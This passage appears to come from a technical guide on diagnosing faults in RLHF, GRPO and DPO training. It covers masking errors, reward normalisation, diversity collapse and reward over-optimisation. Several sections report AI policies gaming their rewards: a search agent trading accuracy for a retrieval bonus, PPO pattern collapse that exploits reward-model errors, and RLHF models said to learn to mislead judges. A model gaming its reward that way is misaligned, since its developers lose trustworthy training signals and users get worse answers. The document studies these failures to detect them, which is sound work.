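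Responses written with ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality setting made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses, yet the average over all responses was less than 4% of the Nerdy rate. These figures come from ChatGPT traffic, but averaging over a mixed batch of training prompts dilutes a habit concentrated in a few of them in the same way.

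### A metric with the same fault as the loss

A metric can't reveal a wrong mask if the program applies the same mask to the metric. Suppose responses have 100 tokens and the mask wrongly leaves out the last 40. On held-out text, the loss on the first 60 tokens stays at 0.5 nats, while the loss on the last 40 rises from 1.5 to 4.0 because the model isn't trained on those positions. The logged loss is 0.5 throughout, but the loss over all 100 tokens rises from 0.9 to 1.9.

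The same can happen with the text that the reward model reads. For example, a function copied from a summarisation task might delete everything after the first blank line from each response. If the first paragraph of a response would score 2 and the whole response −1, the program trains on and logs a score of 2. A held-out evaluation that calls the same function also gives 2.

A useful check is to recompute the logged value for a handful of responses from the raw token ids, using separately written code, and compare the two.

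### Advantages that always have the same mean and spread

Whitening gives advantages a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 whatever the rewards are. Three sets of four rewards show how much it removes:

| Rewards | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Whitened advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0, −1 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| −4, −5, −6, −7 | −5.5 | 1.12 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
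| 0.02, 0.01, 0, −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

In the second row, every response is terrible. In the third, the differences may be only noise in the reward model. Lambert's debugging checklist includes checking for a mean advantage near 0 and a stable standard deviation, and all three batches pass. The test still helps find errors in the whitening code, but only the raw rewards can show whether the responses are good.

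A GRPO group with equal rewards contributes no policy gradient, and the mean reward doesn't show how many such groups there are. Take right-or-wrong rewards and groups of eight responses. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, all eight rewards agree with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. Here are two batches with the same mean reward of 0.5:

- Every prompt has $p = 0.5$. Fewer than 1% of groups have equal rewards.
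- Half the prompts have $p = 0.98$ and half have $p = 0.02$. About 85% of groups have equal rewards, so only 15% of the batch teaches the policy anything.

Lambert lists groups with equal rewards as a silent bug, because dividing zero by zero produces "not a number". His GRPO code adds 0.0001 to the standard deviation, so the advantages in these groups are exactly 0 instead. This keeps the run going but removes the only obvious symptom. Logging the share of groups with equal rewards makes the problem visible again. Exact ties are rare with a reward model, so logging the median standard deviation within groups serves the same purpose there.

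Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* warns that this may bias training by question difficulty. In a group of eight with one correct answer, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division triples the advantages. With four correct answers it is 0.5, so the division only doubles them. Setting `scale_rewards=False` turns the division off. The size of the updates then depends on the raw reward scale, and the spread of the advantages becomes informative again.

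### Text that users never see

A metric can be correct for the training samples and still mislead, because users read different text. Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance at each token of drifting into nonsense and never recovers. About 5% of responses will have gone wrong after 53 tokens, and 39% after 500. A team that trains and evaluates on 53-token samples would therefore measure a small problem, while users who get long answers would see nonsense much more often.

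Decoding settings can hide faults in the same way. An evaluation at a low temperature rarely samples the improbable tokens that users will sometimes get at temperature 1. Testing under only one system prompt can also hide faults. OpenAI applied the reward behind the goblin mentions only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt. An evaluation that used only the Nerdy prompt would have missed this spread.

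### One short and one long response

Averaging per token and averaging per response give different results for the same batch. Suppose a batch contains a 10-token response with a KL to the reference of 0.5 nats per token and a 90-token response with 0.1 nats per token. The next table shows three common averages for this batch and how they change when the long response grows to 390 tokens.

| Average of the KL | 10 and 90 tokens | 10 and 390 tokens, extra tokens at 0.1 | 10 and 390 tokens, extra tokens at 0.02 |
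|---|---|---|---|
| Mean per response, then over responses | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Sum per response, then mean over responses | 7 | 22 | 10 |

In the middle case, the policy's distance from the reference is unchanged on every kind of token, yet one curve is flat, one falls by a fifth and one triples. In the last case, the extra tokens are filler that is also likely under the reference model. Both per-token averages fall, which looks like an improvement, but the answer has only become longer. The same arithmetic applies to entropy and supervised loss. Plotting mean response length next to each average makes such shifts easier to recognise.

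The choice of average also affects what the policy learns. Lambert writes that averaging per response can bias a model away from long answers. According to nano-verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, the documentation of a training library, GRPO instead makes responses artificially long, especially incorrect ones. The two claims fit together once the sign of the advantage enters. With per-response averaging, each token's weight is the advantage divided by the response's length:

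| Response | Advantage | Weight per token at 100 tokens | Weight per token at 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than its group | +1 | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Worse than its group | −1 | −0.01 | −0.001 |

Training encourages short good responses the most and discourages long bad ones the least, so good responses should tend to get shorter and bad ones longer. If good responses go from 200 tokens to 150 and an equal number of bad ones go from 200 to 250, the mean length is still 200. Logging length separately for responses with positive and negative advantages would show the change.

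nano-verl blames the way GRPO normalises rewards within a group, but the remedy it describes, Dr. GRPO, divides the summed token losses by a global constant. The table supports the remedy better than the explanation, because the bias comes from dividing by each response's own length. Averaging over all tokens also removes that division, though Lambert warns that it may favour verbose answers.

### Good responses that are all alike

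A score for one response can't measure how much it resembles the others. For example, 16 responses to one prompt might be spread evenly over four ideas, each response scoring 2.0. Later, 13 of the 16 might use the same idea, with the other three ideas appearing once each. If every response still scores 2.0, the mean doesn't change, but the entropy of the ideas falls from 1.39 to 0.69 nats, equivalent to going from four equally common ideas to two.

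In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured this effect in 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter open model, drawing 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks with identical sampling settings. In creative writing, the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 for the pretrained model to about 2.6 for the finished models. A language model judge still preferred the finished models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. The loss of diversity would not have shown up in a reward curve or a win rate.

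Their main measure is the average distance in meaning between responses to the same prompt. This table gives the change at each stage, in percentage points of the pretrained model's diversity:

| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
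| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the study by Karouzos and colleagues, reinforcement learning removed little diversity on average. But on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the Instruct model's reinforcement learning stage removed 37% of the original diversity. They attribute this loss to the programmatic reward, which concentrates probability on the most common correct strategy. All the reinforcement learning in the study used such rewards and no KL penalty, so the size of the effect may differ in RLHF.

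*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that diversity dropped at every training stage of an earlier model, OLMo-2-7B, including the last one, reinforcement learning with programmatic rewards. It sampled ten responses to each of 300 prompts and fixed its statistical comparisons in advance. Its result conflicts with the small increase for Olmo 3's Think model. One explanation from Karouzos and colleagues is that Think had already lost so much diversity in supervised training that little was left to lose.

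An engineer logging diversity has to measure meaning as well as wording. In Karouzos and colleagues' creative writing test, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 for the Think model, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The model told similar stories in more varied words. For the same reason, the policy's token entropy may look normal while its ideas converge. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) makes a similar distinction in mathematics between different wording and different approaches to a problem.

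Labelling the attributes of samples can show which ones have become uniform. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) had language models write stories that begin "Once upon a time" and used another model to label each story's location, genre, main character's name and five other attributes. The labels had substantially lower entropy for instruction-tuned models than for pretrained ones. Counting such labels for a few dozen samples takes little code, and a result such as "14 of 16 stories are set in a village" is easier to act on than a distance between embeddings.

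Training is meant to remove wrong answers, and some diversity is lost with them. Karouzos and colleagues separated this expected loss from real narrowing by measuring diversity among correct responses only. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the drop remained, so most of it was real narrowing. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, only 38% remained.

### How well curves predict a failure

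In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a run's curves could be used to predict its failure. They compared 100 failed runs with 200 healthy ones, drawn from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Each monitor checked the log at up to four points in a run, always before the failure, and could raise at most one alarm. Its threshold allowed about one false alarm per five healthy runs.

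| Monitor | Failures caught |
|---|---|
| Rule for loss spikes | 17% |
| Rule for the gradient norm | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model that also read the configuration and code | 36% |
| Boosted decision trees on curve statistics | 41% |

The 95% interval for the best monitor runs from 32% to 51%. A threshold on the KL caught 51%, but Zhao and colleagues exclude it because 38 of the 100 failures had been labelled using a KL criterion.

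Even the best monitor would be hard to rely on. It caught 41 failures but also raised false alarms on 41 healthy runs (20.5% of them), so half its alarms were wrong. If only one run in twenty failed, about nine alarms in ten would be wrong. The monitors were also less accurate further ahead of a failure. With logs ending 2% of the training budget before the failure, the best one ranked a failing run above a healthy one 74% of the time. At 10% of the budget, this fell to 67%.

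The study counts a run as failed if its metrics show a KL blow-up, a reward collapse, a loss jump without recovery, or values that are infinite or "not a number". Every failure in it therefore eventually showed in the curves. A run whose curves stayed normal while its text got worse would count as healthy. The 41% is a measure of early warning for visible failures and can't be used to estimate how many invisible ones a monitor would catch. Zhao and colleagues suggest that better warnings may come from the outputs, data, gradients and checkpoints that a researcher would inspect next.

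### The claims about "evaluation blindness"

*Evaluation Blindness* describes failures that no deployed measurement can distinguish from normal operation. It calls the blindness "incidental" if an available but unused measurement would have revealed the failure, and "structural" if no function of the available signals could. Most of the faults in this section are incidental, because a minimum score, a count of equal-reward groups or a diversity measure would expose them.

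The paper offers little evidence about training. Three of its four training cases (reward hacking, benchmark contamination and loss of diversity) are known phenomena that it describes in its new terms. The fourth, an error in TRL's GRPO code, is the only implementation bug, and the paper shows no curves from an affected run. It states that loss, reward and benchmark scores looked normal, but also that the number of affected runs is unknown.

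The paper probably also overstates the bug's reach when it says that every TRL run with sequence-level importance sampling had corrupted KL gradients until the fix. The error was in a correction to the KL term, and runs that followed Hugging Face's documented recipe for GSPO, the best-known sequence-level method, had no KL term to corrupt because the recipe sets the KL coefficient to 0.

The paper also calls this bug structural, arguing that only a comparison with an outside specification could have revealed it. But its summary table lists an audit of the per-token ratios as another way to detect it. An engineer could have run that audit on a single stored batch, so the bug is incidental rather than structural. The case doesn't show that such errors are undetectable or how common they are.

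The paper cites its strongest number from Pandey's study of deployed agents, in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5.

### What to log besides averages

Training libraries offer little help with this. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 frameworks for reinforcement learning on language models in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*. By their assessment, 13 have some way of validating capabilities, but none has "risk auditing", their term for finding harmful changes that capability scores may hide. Engineers will usually have to add the following measurements themselves.

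**Quantiles and extremes.** The 1st, 10th, 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of each response's score, length and KL show a bad minority that the mean hides. The log should also record the minimum and maximum of token-level quantities such as the probability ratio, with the text around the most extreme token so that nobody has to search for it later. A larger batch alone makes the extremes look worse. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of 512 is typically 3.0 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 8,192 is about 3.8 below.

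Frequent logging helps too. Zhao and colleagues found that every forecasting method lost most of its skill on sparsely logged runs.

Score, length and the share of truncated responses should have separate curves for each dataset, system prompt, language and reward function. OpenAI found the cause of the goblins this way. It compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words, and in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

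Scores from small sources need to be pooled across batches. A source that supplies 2.5% of a 512-response batch has about 13 responses. If their scores have a standard deviation of 1, the mean has a standard error of 0.28. Pooling 20 batches reduces this to 0.06.

**Text from fixed prompts.** The policy should answer the same prompts at every checkpoint, so that changes in the text can't come from changes in the prompts. It should use the template, length limit and decoding settings that users will get. A second set of samples, generated with the training settings, shows whether a symptom appears under only one of the two setups. Each record should contain the token ids, the text with special tokens visible, the score, the random seed and the sampling settings.

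The number of samples determines which faults a reader can find. If 2% of responses are ruined, the chance that a set of 50 contains none of them is 36%, while for a set of 200 the chance is less than 2%. A reader needs several samples per prompt to see whether the answers are becoming uniform. This is much more obvious when reading all the answers to one prompt together than when reading one answer to each of many prompts.

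In a blind comparison with the starting model, a reader gets two unlabeled responses to the same prompt in random order, one from the current checkpoint and one from the model before reinforcement learning. The reader picks the better one and writes down why. Without blinding, someone who has watched the reward rise for a week may see improvement because they expect it.

With 100 comparisons and no real difference, the win rate still varies by about 5 percentage points, so a 55% win rate is weak evidence of a real difference. Small evaluations can also put checkpoints in the wrong order. Verma reports that a ranking based on 36 samples changed when he expanded the evaluation to 500.

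A win rate has the same weakness as a mean score, since responses are judged one at a time. Karouzos and colleagues found that better stories came with fewer kinds of story. To catch this pattern, some of the comparisons should have the reader judge which model's set of eight responses to the same prompt is more varied.

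## Rising reward with worsening text

If the reward keeps rising while readers like the text less, the optimiser is working but the reward no longer measures quality. One possible cause is an input fault, where the reward model receives the wrong text or the program misuses its score. The other is over-optimisation, where the scoring works as intended but the policy has learned to exploit the reward model's errors. The reward curve can look the same in both cases, but an input fault needs a code change, while over-optimisation calls for better preference data, a stronger penalty or a shorter run.

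### Text that the reward model never receives

A reward model has a length limit, and many programs cut longer inputs without a warning. Suppose the limit is 1,024 tokens, the prompt has 900 and the response has 400. If the program cuts from the end, the last 276 tokens of the response never reach the reward model, and the policy can fill them with nonsense without lowering the score. If it cuts from the start, it removes the first 276 tokens of the prompt, which may contain the question.

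Two quick tests find such gaps. The first replaces the last 100 tokens of a long response with random words and scores it again. If the score doesn't change, those tokens never reached the reward model. The second swaps the prompts between responses and scores them again. An answer to a different question should usually score much lower, so if the average score hardly changes, the reward model is not using the prompt.

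A wrong chat template is harder to notice, because all the words are there. The reward model learned from conversations with particular markers between the turns. If the program formats the text with the policy's template instead, the reward model reads markers it never met in training, but it still returns a number. A constant shift in all scores would be harmless. A change in their order is not, because the policy then learns whatever text happens to score well in the wrong format. The check is to print the token ids that reach the reward model and compare them with a formatted example from its training data. (Even with the right tokens, the program can still read the score at the wrong position or attach it to the wrong token.)

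### Scores that depend mostly on the prompt

Hugging Face's FAQ warns that the prompt may dominate the reward, although the policy can't change the prompt. The usual training loss for reward models explains how this can happen. For a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, it is

$$-\log \sigma\left(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\right)$$

Adding any function of the prompt, $b(x)$, to both scores leaves their difference unchanged. Training therefore doesn't determine each prompt's average score, and these averages can differ widely across prompts.

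Suppose the average rewards of different prompts have a standard deviation of 3, while the rewards of responses to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5. Differences between responses to the same prompt then account for 2.7% of the variance in reward. If the data order replaces a tenth of the batch, swapping prompts that average −3 for prompts that average +3, the mean reward rises by 0.6 with no change in the policy. Plotting the reward on a fixed set of prompts prevents this false improvement.

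GRPO subtracts each group's mean reward, which cancels the prompt's contribution. PPO relies on the value model to learn that contribution. Until the value model has learned it, the advantages mostly favor responses to high-scoring prompts, regardless of what those responses contain.

The FAQ suggests subtracting the score of the prompt alone, but the average score of several reference-model responses to the same prompt is a safer baseline. A reward model trained only on complete responses may give a meaningless score to a prompt with no response.

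### A flipped sign and fluent text

In 2019, a bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code flipped the sign of the reward during a sentiment experiment. By their account, a reversed reward normally leads to gibberish. Here the bug had reversed the KL penalty as well, so the model kept writing fluent English while training pushed it towards negative sentiment.

They don't print the faulty formula, but only one combination of signs fits this outcome. With $r$ for the reward model's score, the possibilities are:

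| Quantity that training maximises | Expected text |
|---|---|
| $r - \beta\,\text{KL}$ | high-scoring and fluent, as intended |
| $-r + \beta\,\text{KL}$ | low-scoring and increasingly incoherent |
| $r + \beta\,\text{KL}$ | increasingly incoherent |
| $-r - \beta\,\text{KL}$ | low-scoring and fluent |

Flipping the whole total gives the second row. Flipping the KL term once more gives the last row, where the penalty works normally again. The best policy for that objective is

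$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which picks from text that the reference model finds plausible and favours the lowest scores. The labelers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations. The model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt.

The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggest letting any labeler stop a run, much as Toyota's workers can stop a production line by pulling a cord. A KL curve would have been little help, because the KL penalty was still keeping the model close to the original. The reward curve rises if the program logs the score after the sign error and falls if it logs the reward model's raw output, so logging both makes the fault obvious.

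Swapped labels in the preference data have the same effect and are harder to catch. If the held-out pairs are swapped in the same way, the reward model's measured accuracy is as high as it would be with correct labels. Published formulas can also contain sign errors. The formula for the reward model's loss in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) adds a log-likelihood term that it should subtract. Implementing the formula as printed would train the model to make preferred responses less likely.

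### A judge without the story

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (ICLR 2025) reports that RLHF made models better at convincing people but no better at the task. Human judges had 3 to 10 minutes to check answers on two datasets, QuALITY (questions about long stories) and APPS (programming problems). A second team reran part of the code and concluded that faults in the input may explain much of the result (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, ICLR Blogposts).

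In the QuALITY task, the policy receives a story and a question with two possible answers, then chooses one and argues for it. The code cut the stories to fit a limit of 482 tokens. When the second team had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, it judged that about 86 to 88% of them lacked enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received the question, the answers and the argument but none of the story, so it could judge whether an argument sounded convincing but couldn't check it against the story.

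Using the original setup, the second team reproduced the reported rise in reward and slight fall in accuracy. In the samples, their trained policies gave the same letter in about 98% of answers, A in some runs and B in others. The supervised checkpoint already answered B in 88.5% of cases, so reinforcement learning had not created the bias.

Accuracy also had little room to rise because the stories were cut. A perfect reader who answered correctly whenever the information was there and guessed otherwise would reach only about 57%. The original policy went from roughly 52% to 50%, but this lack of improvement is weak evidence of how RLHF affects a model that is given the information it needs to answer.

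The second team then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. To test the effect of the missing text alone, they cut the story again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the models needed the full story to learn the task. But accuracy did not fall as reward rose, as it had in the original run.

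This last result conflicts with the claim in ICLR Blogposts that missing information caused all the reward hacking in the simulation. If it had, reintroducing the cuts should have brought the hacking back. The older model or the original prompts must have contributed, and the second team didn't test which. They also examined only one of the two reward models used for QuALITY and did not repeat the study with human judges. For APPS, they found that the code cut about a third of the prompts, but they did not rerun the training.

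The original team replied that the limited information was deliberate. They said that people with little time can't check a long article either, and that earlier experiments on supervision also withheld the text from the judge. They added that common training frameworks truncate inputs, that companies with less computing power may have to do the same, and that nothing in their setup explicitly rewarded deception.

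The reply is reasonable for the judge, since in practice a judge may have less information than the policy. But it doesn't justify withholding the evidence from the policy, because a policy that can't determine the answer earns no extra reward for reading honestly. ICLR Blogposts also points out that the paper never mentions these choices. But if truncation is as common as the original team believes, the same fault could affect many ordinary RLHF runs.

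### The over-optimisation curve

Even with the right inputs, a reward model only approximates human judgement. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the effect of optimising a policy against a reward model. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then trained the policy against a proxy and used the gold model's score as the measure of its true quality.

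The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$ as the policy's distance from its starting point, the gold gain in the reinforcement learning runs followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants ($\beta$ here is not the strength of the KL penalty). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. The shape around the peak is the same for all values of the constants:

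| KL, as a multiple of KL at the peak | Gold gain, relative to the peak | Proxy gain, relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92% | 141% |
| 4 | 61% | 200% |
| 7.4 | 0% | 272% |

The last column assumes that the proxy gain is proportional to $d$, which only roughly matches what Gao and colleagues saw at large distances. The table shows why the decline is easy to miss. At twice the KL of the peak, the policy has lost only 8% of its gain. At four times that KL, it is much worse than at the peak but still better than the starting model.

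A gap between proxy score and true reward is normal, even when true quality isn't falling. If the proxy's errors were independent of the true reward, and both were normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of true reward on average, so true quality would never fall. A fall means the policy has found text on which the reward model is systematically wrong.

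In these experiments, a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL but no higher gold score. The penalty acted like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the settings. They also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model sooner.

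Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, with $M$ comparisons and a KL of at most $K$, the true gain can't exceed

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among responses, and $p$ is the share of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. In the most generous case, $p = 1$, the limit stops rising at a KL of 8.7 nats with 3,000 comparisons and at 13.3 nats with 300,000. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the largest possible gain by only 24%.

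In Aouad and colleagues' experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a formula of this form explained 97 to 99% of the variation. They tested best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of several responses, and a direct reweighting of the starting policy, but not PPO. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so 13.3 nats does not work as a safety limit for KL in a PPO log.

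### Pattern collapse in a PPO run

Engineers rarely have a gold reward model, so they need warning signs in the ordinary logs. Zheng and colleagues looked for such signs in 2023 by running plain PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model. The training loss converged and the reward climbed, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the responses correspondingly better. In what Zheng and colleagues call pattern collapse, the policy had settled into fixed patterns that earned unusually high scores.

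When the reward and the human judgements diverged, three other curves changed markedly: the KL to the reference rose, the responses became longer, and their perplexity fell. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average negative log-probability per token. If that average falls from 1.5 nats to 0.7, the perplexity falls from 4.5 to 2.0, so the policy's next token has become much more predictable. If the policy has settled on a stock pattern, its responses should be long, predictable and far from the reference. The distribution of scores also developed a long tail, which the mean reward does not show.

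The reward model's errors suggest what the policy may have exploited. Zheng and colleagues inspected the test pairs on which the reward model's scores conflicted most with human preferences. In the Chinese pairs, it gave the higher score to the noticeably longer answer, which often contained invented facts. In the English pairs, it gave low scores to answers that admitted a lack of information. For example, when a prompt asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi pastry, it scored a confident reply calling kleicha a porridge above one that asked for more details.

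The three curves are a reason to read samples, but they don't prove a collapse. Zheng and colleagues chose them by comparing good and bad policies after the fact. Length and perplexity also moved in the same direction early in all their runs, including the stable ones. Normalising and clipping the rewards kept training stable for a while, but only a penalty on KL or entropy gave lasting stability. This is consistent with the finding that a KL penalty acts like early stopping, since a stable run can still have a poor trade-off between KL and quality.

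High held-out accuracy also did not guarantee good PPO results with their reward models. After 200 training steps, accuracy was about as high as after a full pass over the data, but PPO gave unsatisfactory results when it started from the 200-step model.

### A search agent with a five-part reward

Verma describes over-optimisation of a programmatic reward, which rules out a learned judge as the cause. The policy was an agent that answered questions with a search tool. Its reward was a correctness score (F1 word overlap with the right answer) plus a bonus for using words from the retrieved passages, minus penalties for too many tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls.

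The book's introduction mentions a reward that "climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell". The detailed record gives a different sequence:

| Step | Training score | Exact match on held-out questions | Other observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | rising | about 26.8% | use of retrieved text improving |
| 1,000 | about 0.50 | about 19.9% | 88% on the retrieved-text measure, about one search per question |
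| 1,302 | collapsed | bad | responses growing and reaching the length limit |
| 1,416 | collapsed again | bad | after doubling the maximum length |

The score and the accuracy had therefore diverged by step 1,000. By step 1,302 the score itself had collapsed, and the failure was obvious from the reward curve. It could have been detected at least 300 steps earlier, but only from the held-out questions. The behavioural measures did not reveal it, because an agent that searches once and uses what it finds looks efficient.

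Training favoured this trade because it raised the total reward. Suppose the bonus for retrieved text has a weight of 0.2 and the measure rises from 50% to 88%. That adds 0.076 to the reward, while losing 6.9 points of accuracy subtracts about 0.069, for a net gain of about 0.007.

Verma concludes from the second collapse that the reward's structure was at fault, not the length limit. The experiment does count against the length limit, but it doesn't rule out other causes, such as the learning rate. His remedy makes the other parts of the reward depend on correctness:

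$$r = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1) \times (\text{bonus} - \text{penalties})$$

A completely wrong answer now earns 0 whatever else the agent does, and a completely right one earns 73% of the other terms. According to Verma, the hacking then stopped. However, the formula also removes the penalties from wrong answers, so failing after fifty searches scores the same as failing after one. A prompt also gives GRPO no training signal if every response to it is completely wrong.

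An RLHF program that adds a length penalty or a safety score to its reward model has the same weakness. Plotting each part separately shows which one is raising the total.

### DPO: a growing margin and a less likely answer

DPO has no reward curve, so its users often watch the margin between preferred and rejected responses instead. The margin can grow while the preferred response becomes less likely, as happened in the DPO runs of Huang and colleagues. The loss permits this because it is $-\log\sigma(m)$ and so depends only on the margin $m$, which is $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' changes in log-probability since the start. Subtracting the same amount from both log-probabilities leaves $m$ unchanged. The following two outcomes of training, with $\beta = 0.1$, therefore have the same loss:

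| | Change in log-probability, preferred | Change in log-probability, rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response gains | +3 | −7 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| Both responses lose | −3 | −13 | 1.0 | 0.313 |

In the second outcome, the preferred response is 20 times less likely than at the start. The lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair, and the loss for that pair does not depend on their quality.

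It remains to explain why training would take this route, since the gradient pushes the preferred response up. The reason is that both responses share the same weights. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. For a small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$,

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) \approx \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left(\lVert g_c \rVert^2 - g_c \cdot g_r\right)$$

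$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) \approx \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left(g_c \cdot g_r - \lVert g_r \rVert^2\right)$$

The difference between these changes is proportional to $\lVert g_c - g_r \rVert^2$, which is never negative, so a small step on a pair never shrinks that pair's margin. But the preferred response becomes less likely whenever $g_c \cdot g_r$ is larger than $\lVert g_c \rVert^2$. For example, if $\lVert g_c \rVert^2 = 4$, $\lVert g_r \rVert^2 = 9$ and $g_c \cdot g_r = 5$, the change is −1 unit for the preferred response and −4 for the rejected one, so the margin grows by 3. This is most likely to happen when the two responses are similar, because their gradients point in similar directions.

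A fall in the log-probability of preferred responses is not always harmful, since some of the probability may go to other good answers. Samples are needed to tell whether the text has become worse. Plotting the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses separately shows when to check samples, and adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses works against the fall.

DPO over-optimises in the same way as PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality for DPO and related methods. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the relation between KL and win rate with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not eliminate the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

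### Tests that tell the causes apart

The quickest test is to rescore a few dozen saved responses in a separate script, using the same reward model weights and the formatting code from the model's original release. If the new scores differ from those logged in training by more than rounding and any known rescaling can explain, the training program is giving the reward model incorrect input.

Pairs of responses in which the better one is known can test the reward model directly. Hugging Face's FAQ recommends extreme cases, such as clearly positive and clearly negative sentences for a sentiment reward. A larger set is better at revealing partial faults. On 200 pairs, guessing gets 50% right on average, with a standard error of 3.5 points, so it is easy to distinguish from a reward model that normally gets 70% right. Some pairs should have a worse answer that is longer, more confident or copied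 from the prompt, since a reward model may favour any of these traits.

A second set of pairs should come from the current policy, with fresh human labels. A reward model can be accurate on the responses it learned from and fail on the new kind of text that the policy has moved towards. The expected results are:

| Cause | Independent copy | Original pairs | Pairs from the current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
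| Truncated input or wrong template | different scores | accuracy reduced, often near 50% | accuracy reduced |
| Flipped sign in the training program | same size, opposite sign | far below 50% | usually below 50% |
| Reward model trained without needed information | same scores | near 50% on factual pairs | near 50% on factual pairs |
| Over-optimisation | same scores | normal | well below normal |

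The third row is the QuALITY case. The independent copy doesn't reveal the fault, because the reward model was built to work without the story.

Comparing responses of equal length shows how much of a gain comes from length. Suppose responses grew from 100 to 200 tokens during training and the mean score rose from 1.0 to 1.8. If an extra 100 tokens added 0.7 points among the starting model's responses to the same prompts, length accounts for most of the 0.8-point rise. People can then compare early and late responses whose lengths differ by less than 10%. But some questions need longer answers, so matching lengths can hide a real improvement, and the DPO result above shows that over-optimisation can persist after a length correction.

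The final judgement has to come from people or from a judge that the policy did not train against. The judge needs all the information required to check the answer, including the story. A language model judge may share the reward model's errors if both were trained on the same preference data.

The comparison should include a checkpoint from the middle of the run. A policy at four times the KL at which quality peaked can beat the starting model and still be clearly worse than an earlier checkpoint, so a test against the starting model alone would miss the decline. A 55% preference for the middle checkpoint is weak evidence after 100 comparisons but is two standard errors above chance after about 400.

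## Finding the faulty component

Most symptoms of a failed RLHF run can have several causes, so finding the faulty component means ruling out parts of the program one by one. The first tests are quick because they use one stored batch and little or no training. Most have an exact expected result, so a single failure proves that something is wrong.

| Step | Work needed | What a pass rules out | What it misses |
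|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Save the failing batch | disk space | nothing yet, but later steps become repeatable | – |
| 2. Read the decoded tokens beside their mask | none | wrong template, wrong text in the loss, misplaced reward | numerical errors, unusual rows outside the sample |
| 3. Run at learning rate 0 | a few steps | errors in saving, export and weight transfer | wrong gradients, errors that every pass shares |
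| 4. Recompute log-probabilities independently | one forward pass per response | errors in padding, positions, shift, temperature and loaded weights | wrong advantages, wrong rewards |
| 5. Replace the reward model with a simple rule | a short run | a broken path from the score to the weights | faults in the reward model and its input |
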